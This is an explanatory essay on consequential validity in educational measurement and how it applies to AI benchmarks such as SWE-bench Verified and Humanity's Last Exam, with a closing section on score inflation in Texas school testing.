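# Consequential Validity and AI Benchmarks

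## What benchmarks are used for and what validity means

Consequential validity is a term from educational measurement, the field that designs and studies tests. It is the common name for the part of a validity judgment that concerns the effects of interpreting and using scores, such as which pupils get into a course or what teachers cover in lessons. The American psychologist Samuel Messick argued in the 1980s that these effects belong in the judgment, and specialists have disagreed about this ever since. The dispute matters for artificial intelligence because researchers and companies compare AI systems using standardised tests called benchmarks.

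A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. Many papers use the definition from *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues), which describes a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that represent some task or ability and that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. Under this definition, a set of questions with an answer key becomes a benchmark only once researchers agree to use it for comparison. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) also includes the reference answers, which separate right responses from wrong ones, and the ranking of systems by score, often on a public leaderboard.

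### From one question to a place in the ranking

In 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions. One question is about a small oval bone that hummingbirds have on each side of the tail, embedded in the sheet of tendon where a tail muscle attaches. The test-taker must say how many paired tendons this bone supports.

In *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the model under test is instructed to reply with an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then judges the reply. It receives the question, the reply and the reference answer supplied by the question's author, picks out the final answer from the reply, and marks it "yes" or "no" based only on whether it matches the reference answer. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem itself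 or to argue for a different answer. So if the reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point. Reference answers to questions this hard are sometimes wrong. After two rounds of auditing, the organisers estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set.

The metric is accuracy, the share of questions marked "yes". Each of the 2,500 questions is worth 0.04 percentage points. In the first table of results, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and Grok 2 scored 3.0%, a difference of seven or eight questions. Later models score far above both. The research group Epoch AI publishes logs for most of the benchmarks it runs, so anyone can look up a single reply and see how it was marked.

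Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores were low partly because the organisers tested every candidate question on leading models and discarded those the models could answer. GPT-4o's 2.7% therefore does not mean that it knew 2.7% of what experts know. In their view, a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not by itself show that a model can do research on its own. How a score is interpreted also depends a good deal on who is reading it.

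### Who uses a score

Raji and colleagues trace benchmarks to the early 1960s, when buyers compared computers by running sample tasks on each machine. By 1976, the US government used libraries of these test programs in its purchasing. In the 1980s, IBM and the US defence research agency DARPA brought the method into research on speech and translation. Competing teams got the same data and task, and a referee scored each team. Researchers who used to get new results about twice a year could now test an idea every hour.

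Benchmark scores now have a wider range of readers. Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Eval Factsheets*, distinguish four purposes of evaluation: developing, selecting and deploying models, and doing research. Branford and Kraft adopt this list and add journalists, who report scores as news of AI progress. Safety teams should be listed separately, because they have a different question to answer than buyers do.

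| User | What they decide | What they need from the score |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Whether a new method beats the old one | A sound link to the ability in question, and results others can reproduce |
| Developers | What to change in a model they are building | Speed, and detail about errors |
| Buyers | Which of several models to adopt | Clear differences on tasks like their own |
| Operators and regulators | Whether a system is fit to put into service | Coverage of rare but costly failures |
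| Safety teams | Whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability | An absolute level, since a rank is not enough |
| Journalists and forecasters | What to tell the public about progress | A number that stands for something outside the test |

Bordes and colleagues point out that these needs favor different benchmark designs. Developers want a quick test, while people responsible for deployment want a cautious one. Yet everyone tends to read the same few scores. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, as part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous abilities. Under that policy, the ability to do software engineering unaided was a key component of a "Medium" risk level. Within two years, announcements of new models routinely included the same score, and customers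 and reporters read it as a measure of which model codes best.

Regulators also use benchmark scores. Branford and Kraft interpret the European Union's AI Act as requiring benchmarking of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems. Forecasters want benchmarks to help answer broader questions. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) starts with whether AI can do a person's whole job and goes on to whether it can do AI research.

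Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy about how they use benchmarks. All three groups trusted scores to show that one model had improved on another, but they differed on how useful scores were beyond that. One research team lead said that a paper which fails to beat the benchmark does not get published. A software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or hold one back, because of a benchmark. A very bad score could end a project, but a good one was not enough to secure a launch. A policy researcher wanted to know what a model can do in absolute terms, which a ranking does not show. An engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to compare the health of two people. The participants were volunteers, all in the United States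 and many recruited through professional networks, so the interviews cannot show how common each attitude is. They do show that how useful a score is depends on who is using it and for what.

### Why a test is not valid in itself

The standard reference in educational measurement is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, most recently in 2014. It defines a construct as the concept or characteristic that a test is designed to measure, such as mathematics achievement, depression or self-esteem. For AI benchmarks, the construct may be reasoning, coding skill or safety. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of scores for a given use.

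By that definition, the phrase "the validity of the test" is incorrect, and the *Standards* explicitly reject it. Evidence has to support a claim about the scores, and people make different claims about the same scores. For example, a school that uses a mathematics test to place pupils in an advanced course needs evidence that the course depends on the skills in the test, and that high scorers do better in the course than low scorers. Even with both, the school would have no reason to think that the same scores show which teachers are good, because that is a different claim and needs its own evidence.

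AI researchers often use a shorter definition. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. This definition is convenient, but it makes validity sound like a fixed property of the test and leaves out how the scores are used.

People can interpret a coding score of 60% in different ways. One reader concludes that the model is better than a rival that scored 50%. Another concludes that it could fix 60% of the bugs in real software. A safety team might conclude that it is not yet skilled enough to be dangerous without supervision. Good evidence for the ranking gives little support to the claim about real software and less to the claim about danger.

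### Measuring too little and measuring something else

An interpretation of a test score can fail because the test measures less than the construct or because it also measures something else. The first problem, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a test leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. For example, a children's reading test that contains only short news items underrepresents reading comprehension. A child who follows news items well but struggles to follow stories gets a score that overstates how well they read.

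SWE-bench Verified has a gap of this kind. Each problem gives the model a real bug report from an open-source project and the project's code from that time. The model writes a change and earns the point only if the changed code passes every hidden test. The volunteers who maintain such projects also want readable code that follows the project's conventions and breaks nothing elsewhere. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written changes without telling them which changes came from an AI. The maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had adopted years earlier. After correcting for this inconsistency, METR still found that they would reject roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

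How much METR's result matters depends on what people infer from the score. METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code, since each had only one attempt and no feedback, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The result may matter little to someone who uses the score only to rank models, but someone who takes a score of 60% to mean that a model can fix 60% of real bugs is badly mistaken.

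Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than what the test is meant to measure. In the classic school example, a pupil who is still learning English takes a mathematics test full of long word problems. The pupil may lose marks because of the reading, so the score understates their mathematical ability. Irrelevant factors can also inflate scores, as when some pupils have seen the questions beforehand.

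Both happened with SWE-bench Verified, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In one problem, the hidden tests call a function named `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve reliably, and they found material flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room at the top of the scale for differences in skill.

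Some models solved unfair problems anyway. One problem's tests required a parameter that its description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the official fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for at least some tasks. If two models were equally good at programming, the one whose training data included the answers would score higher. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which it later audited too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were so strict that they failed working code, while others were too thin to catch incomplete fixes.

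Such flaws can show up in the pattern of scores, even though they are not always visible in the questions. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked which benchmarks rank the models similarly. Two tests of social bias should agree with each other more than either agrees with a test of reasoning, but the accuracy score on BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. A typical BBQ item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or merely because it reasons badly.

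In a subset of the benchmarks, Desai and colleagues also found that a shared answer format predicted similar model rankings better than a shared subject did. They did not control for general ability, which raises a strong model's scores on nearly every benchmark and may explain part of the similarity between BBQ's rankings and those of reasoning tests. Even so, a buyer who wants an unprejudiced model faces much the same problem, because a model with a better BBQ score may be more capable but no less prejudiced.

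### When the score is right

When a decision based on a flawed benchmark score turns out badly, the flaw is an obvious possible cause. If a company buys a coding model because it scored 60% on a benchmark and then has to rewrite half of its output, the company can point to what the tests left out, and the remedy is a better benchmark.

An accurate score can also have large effects. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes DARPA's first speech recognition benchmark, in 1987, on which the most advanced AI of the day did no better than plain statistical methods. By the magazine's account, the result helped bring on an "AI winter", a long period in which interest and funding declined. This could have happened even if the benchmark measured those systems accurately. Similarly, a school might cut music lessons to prepare pupils for a test that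 measures reading very well. The pupils would read better and their scores would be accurate, but they would lose their music lessons.

If a benchmark's scores are accurate enough but using them does harm, is something wrong with the benchmark, or only with how people used the scores?

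## Messick's argument that consequences belong to validity, and the objections

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that the effects of using a test belong in the judgment of its validity, but that a harmful effect does not by itself make the use invalid. These claims seem hard to reconcile, and much of the later dispute comes from people who took up one and ignored the other.

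### People read scores in order to act

For the first half of the twentieth century, most specialists judged a test by its validity, which then meant the correlation between its scores and a criterion, an outside measure such as job performance (Shaw and Crisp, 2011, *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*). The psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote in 1946 that a test "is valid for anything with which it correlates". In the 1950s the profession's official guidance divided validity into types. Content validity concerned whether the questions sampled the subject fairly, criterion validity whether scores predicted an outside measure, and construct validity whether scores reflected an unseen trait such as anxiety. Testers came to use a different type for each kind of test.

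Messick, who worked at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American nonprofit that produces tests, wanted a single judgment of validity in place of several. His argument starts from how people use scores. A college gives an algebra placement test to decide whether each student takes calculus or a remedial course, and interpreting a score as "weak in algebra" already favors the remedial course. Messick therefore defined validity as a judgment about how well evidence and theory support both the interpretations and the actions that people base on scores. He thought the line between the two was blurred, since interpreting a test is one way of using it. Edward Cureton had expressed the idea earlier, writing in a standard 1951 handbook that the essential question was how well a test does its job. Messick found it ironic that theorists had since paid so little attention to the effects of testing.

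Messick argued next that nobody can interpret a score without accepting some judgment of what is good, such as the one implied by the name a test maker gives to what the test measures. Lorrie Shepard, an education researcher at the University of Colorado, repeats one of his examples in her review of the field, *Evaluating Test Validity* (1993). Researchers can label the same behaviour on a test "flexibility versus rigidity" or "confusion versus consistency". A person who keeps changing approach counts as flexible under the first label and confused under the second, and researchers will look for different evidence depending on the label they chose.

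Messick then claimed that the effects of acting on scores are evidence about what the scores mean. He borrowed the idea of a "nomological network", which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl had published in 1955. The network is the set of relationships that a theory predicts between a construct and other things. A theory of self-confidence, for example, might predict that it rises after success at school. If a questionnaire shows no rise in pupils who have just done well, either the theory or the questionnaire is wrong. Messick included both the intended and unintended effects of testing in this network. If the algebra test identifies students who lack the algebra that calculus requires, the remedial course should help low scorers a good deal in calculus and high scorers hardly at all. If it helps nobody, the college has reason to doubt its interpretation of the scores.

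This reason is not conclusive, because the course may be bad. Shepard admits that a study of this kind cannot cleanly distinguish a wrong diagnosis from a treatment that does not work, which is the weakest point in Messick's argument.

Messick developed this argument in ETS reports published between 1979 and 1987. In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*, Messick (1979) treated the adequacy of a test as a scientific question and the appropriateness of a proposed use as an ethical one, but concluded that validity rests on both. In *Evidence and Ethics in the Evaluation of Tests*, Messick (1981) called for evidence and consequences to be judged for both test interpretation and test use. In the book-length report *Validity*, Messick (1987) crossed these two distinctions, between evidence and consequences and between interpretation and use, to describe several facets of a single concept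 of validity.

### One test in all four cells

Messick set the facets out in a table whose rows separate evidence from consequences and whose columns separate interpreting a test from using it. The Gesell School Readiness Screening Test, which American schools gave to children about to start kindergarten, illustrates what goes in each cell. Its developers said it measured "developmental maturity" and advised that children with low scores wait to start.

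| | Interpreting the score | Using the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Construct validity: does the test measure developmental maturity? | Relevance and utility: does the score show which children would gain from waiting? |
| **Consequences** | Value implications: what does the word "maturity" lead people to assume? | Social consequences: what happens to the children who wait? |

Evidence about interpretation is construct validity in the ordinary sense. Shepard reports a 1971 study in which Gesell scores correlated 0.61 with an intelligence test and 0.64 with tasks based on Jean Piaget's theory of child development. If maturity were different from intelligence, the scores should have correlated much more strongly with the developmental tasks than with the intelligence test. The two correlations were about equal, and many of the Gesell tasks were identical or very similar to tasks on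 preschool intelligence tests.

A school that holds children back for low readiness scores also needs evidence that low scorers who wait a year do better in kindergarten than they would have by starting on time. Evidence that low scorers do worse later on is not enough. Shepard found that schools were widely using readiness tests without such evidence.

The consequences of interpretation depend on the word "maturity". Parents and teachers who hear it think of a biological process that unfolds at its own pace, so waiting sounds sensible. If they heard that the test was much like an IQ test, they might ask what the child had had a chance to learn, and whether a year of teaching would do more good than a year of waiting. When schools accepted the name, they also accepted a theory of child development and a treatment, mostly without realizing it.

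Comparative studies of the consequences found that the extra year brought no academic benefit and some emotional harm. Messick also wanted testers to anticipate a test's effects, so that they would know where to look for side effects, and to compare the test with other ways of reaching the same goal. One alternative here is to admit every child and give extra teaching to those who struggle.

The finding that waiting brought no benefit belongs in both cells on the right because it shows a lack of utility and is also a social consequence. Messick acknowledged such overlaps and attributed the "conceptual messiness" to dividing up validity, which he saw as a single concept. In the 1995 version of the table, he wrote construct validity into all four cells.

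Shepard agreed with nearly everything in Messick's table but disliked the table format. In 1993 she warned that researchers would start with the top left cell, treat it as the scientific part, and never get to consequences. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, called the table a mistake because other specialists had by then split it, some between the columns and some between the rows.

Messick also gave testers a checklist of six aspects of construct validity: content (whether the tasks cover the construct), substantive (whether test-takers use the intended mental processes), structural (whether the scoring matches the construct's structure), generalizability (whether scores hold across tasks, groups and settings), external (whether scores relate to other measures as theory predicts) and consequential (what follows from interpreting and using the scores).

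### An effect counts against a test only when a flaw caused it

Messick treated evidence about consequences as one strand in a single judgment about what scores mean and what they justify. He explicitly rejected the idea that consequential validity is a separate property a test could have or lack, though the phrase suggests this. The measurement specialist Gregory Cizek, one of his firmest critics, wrote in 2010 that "consequential validity doesn't exist". Messick would have agreed with the wording, at least, but Newton and Shaw (2015) quote it in *Disagreement over the best way to use the word ‘validity’* to show how far apart the camps are.

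Messick denied that bad effects by themselves make a test invalid, although people also attribute that view to him. He wrote that effects count against validity only if they are traceable consequences of construct underrepresentation (the test left out part of what it was meant to measure) or construct-irrelevant variance (something else affected the scores).

If pupils who are still learning English miss the advanced mathematics class because the placement test uses long word problems, their lost places can be traced to a flaw in the test. If the wording is plain, some pupils may still miss the class because their schools never taught them the mathematics. They lose just as much, but their scores describe them correctly, and Messick classed this second kind of harm as a problem of social policy.

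Good effects also cannot make a score valid, any more than bad effects can make it invalid. Some American employers and agencies had adjusted test scores by group so that more minority applicants would pass. Messick wrote that such adjustments distort the meaning of the scores, whatever their intended social benefit, and that psychologists should keep them distinct from valid measurement. By this reasoning, if a school cuts music lessons to prepare for an accurate reading test, it does its pupils some harm, but that harm is not evidence that the test is invalid.

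Other passages in the same article are broader. Messick defined validity as a summary of the evidence for interpreting and using scores and of the actual and potential consequences of doing so, with no mention of flaws. He also wanted testers to ask whether the effects were consistent with "other social values", and the loss of music lessons might well not be. Most of this is consistent if he meant that testers should examine every effect, since they cannot know beforehand which ones come from a flaw, but should count only those traced to a flaw against the scores. The line about social values is still hard to reconcile with that reading. Newton and Shaw find that his early papers seem to bring ethics into validity and that his later ones look more traditional, which helps explain why both sides can quote him.

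### Has the concept taken on too much?

Two American specialists, James Popham and William Mehrens, complained in 1997 that validity had come to cover too much. Popham accepted that good measurement and good consequences were "related but distinctive concepts", but predicted that combining them "will not be symbiotic, it will be septic". Mehrens used a medical example, which Cizek quotes with approval in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2015). A man has a raised blood level of PSA, a protein doctors measure to look for prostate cancer. Mehrens thought it unwise to confound the question of whether the reading is an accurate sign of cancer with the question of what follows from the man's treatment.

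The example is persuasive because the claim is so narrow. If a clinic says only that a raised reading indicates cancer, complications after surgery have no bearing on that claim. But if it says that a raised reading identifies men whom surgery will help, the best evidence is what happens to those men after surgery. Schools usually make the wider kind of claim, since they give placement tests because they expect the placement to help pupils.

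Messick replied that values had always been part of validity and that he wanted to make them explicit so people could debate them. Messick (1998) repeated in *Consequences of Test Interpretation and Use* that testers make value judgments throughout validation. His critics now accept this too. Cizek lists it among the points on which specialists agree, since somebody has to decide which evidence to collect and how much weight to give it.

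The reply is less effective against the concern about the amount of work. Cizek argues that nobody has produced the single integrated judgment that Messick called for, and takes this as a sign that nobody can. Shepard answers that Cizek should look for a programme of research rather than one publication. She points to long series of studies on college admission tests, on a test battery that American employment services used, and on IQ tests in special education, though she concedes that complete examples are scarce.

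Shepard uses the measurement theorist Michael Kane's approach to decide what to study first. Testers write out each assumption that leads from the score to the decision, then check the most doubtful ones. Kane's example, from 1992, is an algebra placement test like the one described earlier, for which he lists seven assumptions. Some are about the test itself, such as that the questions match the algebra used in calculus and that no systematic error biases the scores. Others are about effects, such as that the remedial course actually teaches the missing algebra and that strong students have little to gain from it. Shepard points out that no number of studies of the questions can make up for missing evidence about the course. Shaw and Crisp quote Kane's general rule from 2006 that validating an interpretation or a use means evaluating the rationale for it.

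Messick liked the approach but saw that whoever writes out the argument may leave something out. Kane's list, for instance, did not cover the scoring rule, which lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. Messick offered his six aspects partly as a check against such omissions.

Shepard, one of the best-known defenders of including consequences in validity, also limits which ones count. She sees a validity question when an unfamiliar computer interface hides how well pupils can write. She excludes the price of a test, whether a school district can afford enough computers to run it, and pure choices of value, such as whether every pupil should follow an academic curriculum.

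Another argument for including consequences in validity is more tactical. Pamela Moss had once left them out of her definition, but by 1992 she had included them, partly because she feared that people would otherwise treat them as unimportant. Newton and Shaw see a similar outlook in Robert Linn's 1997 paper. This argument is about how testers behave, so someone could accept it and still believe that Popham and Mehrens had the stronger logical argument.

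### Valid if the attribute causes the scores

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden proposed a simpler concept of validity in 2004. In their definition, which Shepard quotes, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variations in it causally produce variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid under this definition because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury rise and fall. Its validity does not depend on who reads it or what they do with the reading. On this account, contrary to the *Standards*, validity is a property of the test.

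Borsboom and his colleagues' definition of validity excludes reliability and freedom from bias as well as consequences. Newton and Shaw call it "ultra-conservative" because other critics of Messick still count these two properties as parts of validity. Under the definition, a measuring procedure can be both valid and biased, which Borsboom and his colleagues accept for the sake of a clearer concept.

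Shepard objects that scores have several causes. If intelligence and practice on similar questions both raise people's IQ scores, she argues, the practice is a reason to dispute the test's validity. She thinks the definition works only where the attribute explains all the variation in scores. That reading seems too strict, since the definition requires the attribute to cause differences in scores and doesn't rule out other causes. But if other causes are allowed, the definition is very easy to satisfy. SWE-bench Verified would be a valid measure of coding skill as long as coding skill made some difference to the scores, even though some models had memorised the official fixes.

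Shepard's stronger objection is that a narrower definition of validity would mislead the public. Specialists taught courts, parents and employers to use the word "valid", and those people now take it to mean that a test is adequate for its purpose. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to choose people for better jobs. The tests had a discriminatory impact on Black workers, and the company had no evidence that the scores were related to job performance. The judges wanted tests to measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". Shepard thinks it would be a "bait-and-switch" for specialists now to tell a court that such a test was valid and mean only that intelligence affects the scores.

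The definition's other requirement is that the attribute exists. Temperature exists, but it is far from clear that "reasoning" or "safety" is a single thing in an AI model that could raise or lower scores. Models rank much the same on the bias benchmark BBQ as they do on reasoning tests, so a follower of Borsboom would want to know whether anything called bias is producing the BBQ scores. This is a useful question that Messick's inclusive critics and defenders rarely ask so bluntly.

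### Keeping score meaning apart from test use

Cizek allows more into validity than Borsboom does, but sharply separates the question of what scores mean from the question of whether anyone should use them for a particular purpose. A school might ask whether its biology exam reflects mastery of the biology curriculum, and also whether pupils should have to pass it to get a high school diploma. Excellent evidence on one question cannot make up for poor evidence on the other. If the exam kept more pupils in school, that would support the diploma rule but would not be evidence about whether the exam covered the curriculum.

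Cizek still wants consequences investigated, but separately, after validation, in a step he calls justification. He recommends the methods that evaluators use on public programmes, such as working out who is affected, what they need, and whether the benefits are worth the costs. In his view, evidence of what the scores mean is necessary but never sufficient to justify using them.

Cizek also concedes that an effect of testing can expose a flaw in what the scores mean. The psychologist Robert Guion described an experiment in which men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line while judges rated their speed. The workers stood very close to the line. The women, who had shorter arms on average, packed comfortably, but many of the men were too cramped to move fast. The men's higher failure rate revealed that arm length was affecting scores on a test of packing speed. Cizek says that such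 cases are rare, and adds that the women really were faster at that distance. How rare they are matters a good deal, because each one is a traceable consequence, even though Cizek doesn't call it that.

Shepard replies that nobody can collect evidence about meaning without a use in mind. If a state has just adopted new curriculum standards, anyone checking whether an exam matches the curriculum has to choose between the old standards and the new ones. A district that wants to track its progress toward the new standards should compare the exam with those, but one that means to withhold diplomas from pupils taught under the old standards should compare it with the old ones. Shepard also notes that one of Cizek's own examples of a pure question about meaning, whether college admission tests measure "preparation for success in college", already includes the use.

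She is right about the evidence, but Cizek's distinction still holds, because whether a test measures well and whether to use it can still be separate judgments. A college could decide that an admission test measures preparation very well and still refuse to use it, say because it wants to give a chance to applicants from schools that prepared them badly.

It is less convincing where a benefit is part of what people take the score to mean. In 1982 a US National Research Council panel, with Messick among its leaders, reported on why so many boys and minority children were in separate classes for pupils whom schools then labelled mentally retarded. Schools had used IQ scores to place many of them there. Placement was meant to give children more suitable teaching, but the panel found research showing that teaching in these classes was poor and that the label itself did harm. It concluded that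 no test could be valid for placing children in classes that did not help them.

Cizek could say that the scores were accurate and the classes were bad. The panel's members could answer that schools had read a low score as "this child will do better in a special class", and that this reading was false. Both descriptions are correct, but they differ in how much they include in the meaning of the score, and much of the dispute is about that difference. Once someone writes out in full what a score is supposed to show, people can usually agree on which effects bear on that claim.

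Some of the remaining disagreement is about what the word "validity" means. Newton and Shaw collect textbook definitions that range from whether a test measures "what it purports to measure" to whether decisions based on its scores are defensible. They consider whether specialists should agree on a precise technical meaning, settle for a loose everyday one, or stop using the word.

### The rule in the 2014 *Standards*

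The 2014 *Standards*, the current edition, takes a middle position. It treats evidence about consequences as relevant to validity when the consequences stem from a flaw in the measurement, for example because the test leaves out part of the construct or because something irrelevant affects the scores. Other consequences may still influence a decision about whether to use the test, but they are not evidence against the intended interpretation of the scores.

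The committee illustrates this with an employment test that leads to different hiring rates for different groups. If the gap reflects only an unequal distribution of the skills the test is meant to measure, and those skills matter in the job, it does not count against validity. The gap does count against validity if the test requires sophisticated reading and the job requires very little, even when scores correlate with job performance. The committee adds that the same is true if the test leaves out some skills it could easily have covered, and the groups differ less on those skills than on the ones it includes. In either case, employers cannot interpret the scores as predicting performance equally well for everyone.

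Some consequences fall outside the rule. For example, a personality test may predict job performance even though some applicants find it intrusive and come away with a low opinion of the company. Nothing is wrong with the scores. Employers may disagree about whether to drop the test for this reason or accept some ill will in exchange for better hiring.

The committee treats promised benefits differently. If a publisher says that its test will reduce training costs, validating the test includes providing evidence about those costs. People who recommend testing for a more indirect benefit, such as motivating pupils, also have to support that claim.

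Neither side got everything it wanted from the *Standards*. Cizek accepts four of the five kinds of validity evidence that the *Standards* list but calls consequences the outlier, because they bear on whether to use a test, not on what its scores mean. Shepard defends the edition as the best working definition of validity, in part because dozens of professional bodies and testing companies commented on the drafts. She thinks specialists are free to depart from it as long as they admit they are doing so.

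The rule is hard to apply. Anyone can compare two hiring rates, but showing that the gap comes from difficult reading passages rather than real differences in skill requires a study. Until someone does that study, nobody knows whether the consequence counts, and an employer who never investigates won't find a traceable consequence even if there is one.

### When use changes what scores mean

Washback, a term from language testing, is the effect of a test on what is taught and learned or, for AI, on what models are trained to do. It can be good, as in Shepard's example of a college admission test that might lead schools to teach more writing because it includes a piece of writing. It can also be bad, as when teachers prepare pupils for multiple-choice questions and neglect what those questions cannot measure.

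Bad washback often begins with construct underrepresentation. If a test covered everything worth learning, teachers could teach to it without doing harm. But teachers who closely follow the reading test made up only of short news items will assign fewer stories, and pupils will get worse at reading them. The 2014 *Standards* mention the narrowing of the curriculum among the effects that do not in themselves count against validity. That seems right for the school that dropped music, since nobody meant the reading test to measure music, but wrong for the stories, because reading stories is a part of reading that the test left out.

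Washback can also create a flaw in a test. Suppose a reading test is sound when it is new, but teachers then drill their pupils on close imitations of its questions, and scores rise by more than reading has improved. The questions have not changed, but a high score no longer means what it used to. Messick's rule covers effects on people that result from a flaw in the test, whereas here the effect on people comes first and causes the flaw. A tester who checked the meaning of the scores only once, before anyone had used them, would miss it. Messick allowed for this by insisting that validation is a continuing process, and Cizek agrees that it is never a one-time activity.

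### What each view would ask of a benchmark

The dispute leaves three positions. On the inclusive view, all social consequences of test use belong to the validity judgment. On the traceability view, they bear on validity only when they can be traced to a flaw in the measurement. On the separation view, validity concerns only what scores mean, and people should judge the consequences of use separately. Messick's broadest passages support the inclusive view, but Newton and Shaw find it hard to name anyone who holds it without reservation. Shepard's position is somewhat narrower. The traceability view is Messick's narrower rule and also the rule in the *Standards*. Popham, Mehrens, Cizek and Borsboom all favour some form of separation.

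Suppose that a coding benchmark comes into wide use and has three effects. People with different views of validity would sort them differently.

| Effect | Inclusive view | Traceability view | Separation view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm buys the top-scoring model and has to rewrite its code, because the benchmark ignores readability | Counts | Counts, because the benchmark leaves out part of coding skill | The gap in coverage counts; the firm's loss belongs to a separate study of use |
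| Developers train models on tasks of the same type, and scores rise faster than skill | Counts | Counts once somebody shows that scores and skill have drifted apart | The drift counts; whether the training was a good idea is a separate matter |
| The scores are accurate, and firms stop hiring junior programmers | Counts | Does not count, because no flaw caused it | Does not count, but belongs in the study of use |

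People who hold the inclusive view would want the benchmark's makers to say what good they expect it to do, and to look for harm as well. Shepard compares this to approving a new drug, where researchers have to investigate side effects as well as the intended ones. She writes that older ideas of validity were more like truth in labelling. This is hard to do for a benchmark because its makers seldom know who will use the scores or for what.

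Supporters of the traceability view would ask for a narrower investigation that continues after release. When a buyer is disappointed or a ranking looks odd, someone should check whether the benchmark left something out or rewarded something irrelevant. METR did this kind of work when it had project maintainers review AI-written code. On this view, if the investigators find no flaw, the benchmark's validity is intact, and the hiring of junior programmers is a matter for the firms and perhaps for governments.

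Under the separation view, evidence that the scores measure coding skill would be enough for a developer to call them valid. Cizek would still want a second study, with its own evidence about benefits, costs and the people affected, before a company used the scores to choose a model or to release one.

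## What school testing learned by measuring the effects of tests

Someone has to study a test's effects, whether or not they count as part of its validity. In the 1990s, several American states and cities began to reward and punish schools based on test scores, which let researchers measure the effects of this kind of testing. A test is high-stakes if its scores lead to rewards or penalties, such as making a pupil repeat a year, and low-stakes if they don't.

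### Comparing gains on two tests

If pupils have become better readers, they should do better on any reasonable reading test, including one that nobody prepared them for. Researchers therefore compare gains on the high-stakes test with gains over the same years on a low-stakes test of the same subject, which they call an audit test. The economist Brian Jacob, in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, calls it score inflation when scores rise faster on the high-stakes test than on the audit test.

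The two tests use different scales, so researchers divide each gain by the test's standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. They can then subtract:

score inflation = gain on the high-stakes test − gain on the audit test

*Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) argues that traditional validation is inadequate for judging gains on high-stakes tests. One reason is that a correlation between two tests in a single year shows only whether they rank pupils in much the same order. If drilling adds ten points to every pupil's score on one reading test without improving their reading, the order and the correlation stay the same, so the correlation does not reveal that the gain is inflated.

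### The Texas miracle

In the 1990s, scores on the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to graduate from high school, and the scores affected how schools evaluated teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) as an audit test. NAEP is a federal programme that tests samples of pupils without consequences for them or their teachers.

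Klein and colleagues compared the reading scores of Texas fourth graders in 1994 and 1998. White pupils gained 0.31 standard deviations on the TAAS but only 0.13 on NAEP, so 0.18 of the TAAS gain, more than half, was inflation. The TAAS gain would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd, and the NAEP gain to about the 55th. Black and Hispanic pupils gained even more on the TAAS, up to 0.49, but pupils of color gained only 0.15 on NAEP.

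Officials had credited the state's testing programme with narrowing the gap between white and minority pupils. The gap was shrinking fast on the TAAS but growing slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 the gap between black and white pupils was about half as large on the TAAS as on NAEP. Anyone relying on the state test alone would have concluded that a serious inequality was disappearing.

Texas published the TAAS questions after each exam, and the next year's questions looked much like them. Klein and colleagues think it plausible that schools spent a lot of class time practising those kinds of question, but they did not observe this and say they do not know what caused the larger gains on TAAS. The two tests also differ in content, so some difference in gains would be unsurprising. Low effort on NAEP is a weaker explanation. Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count, but if they try equally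 little in both years, the gain is unaffected. Some pupils had reached the top of the TAAS scale, which would have made its gains look smaller than they were.

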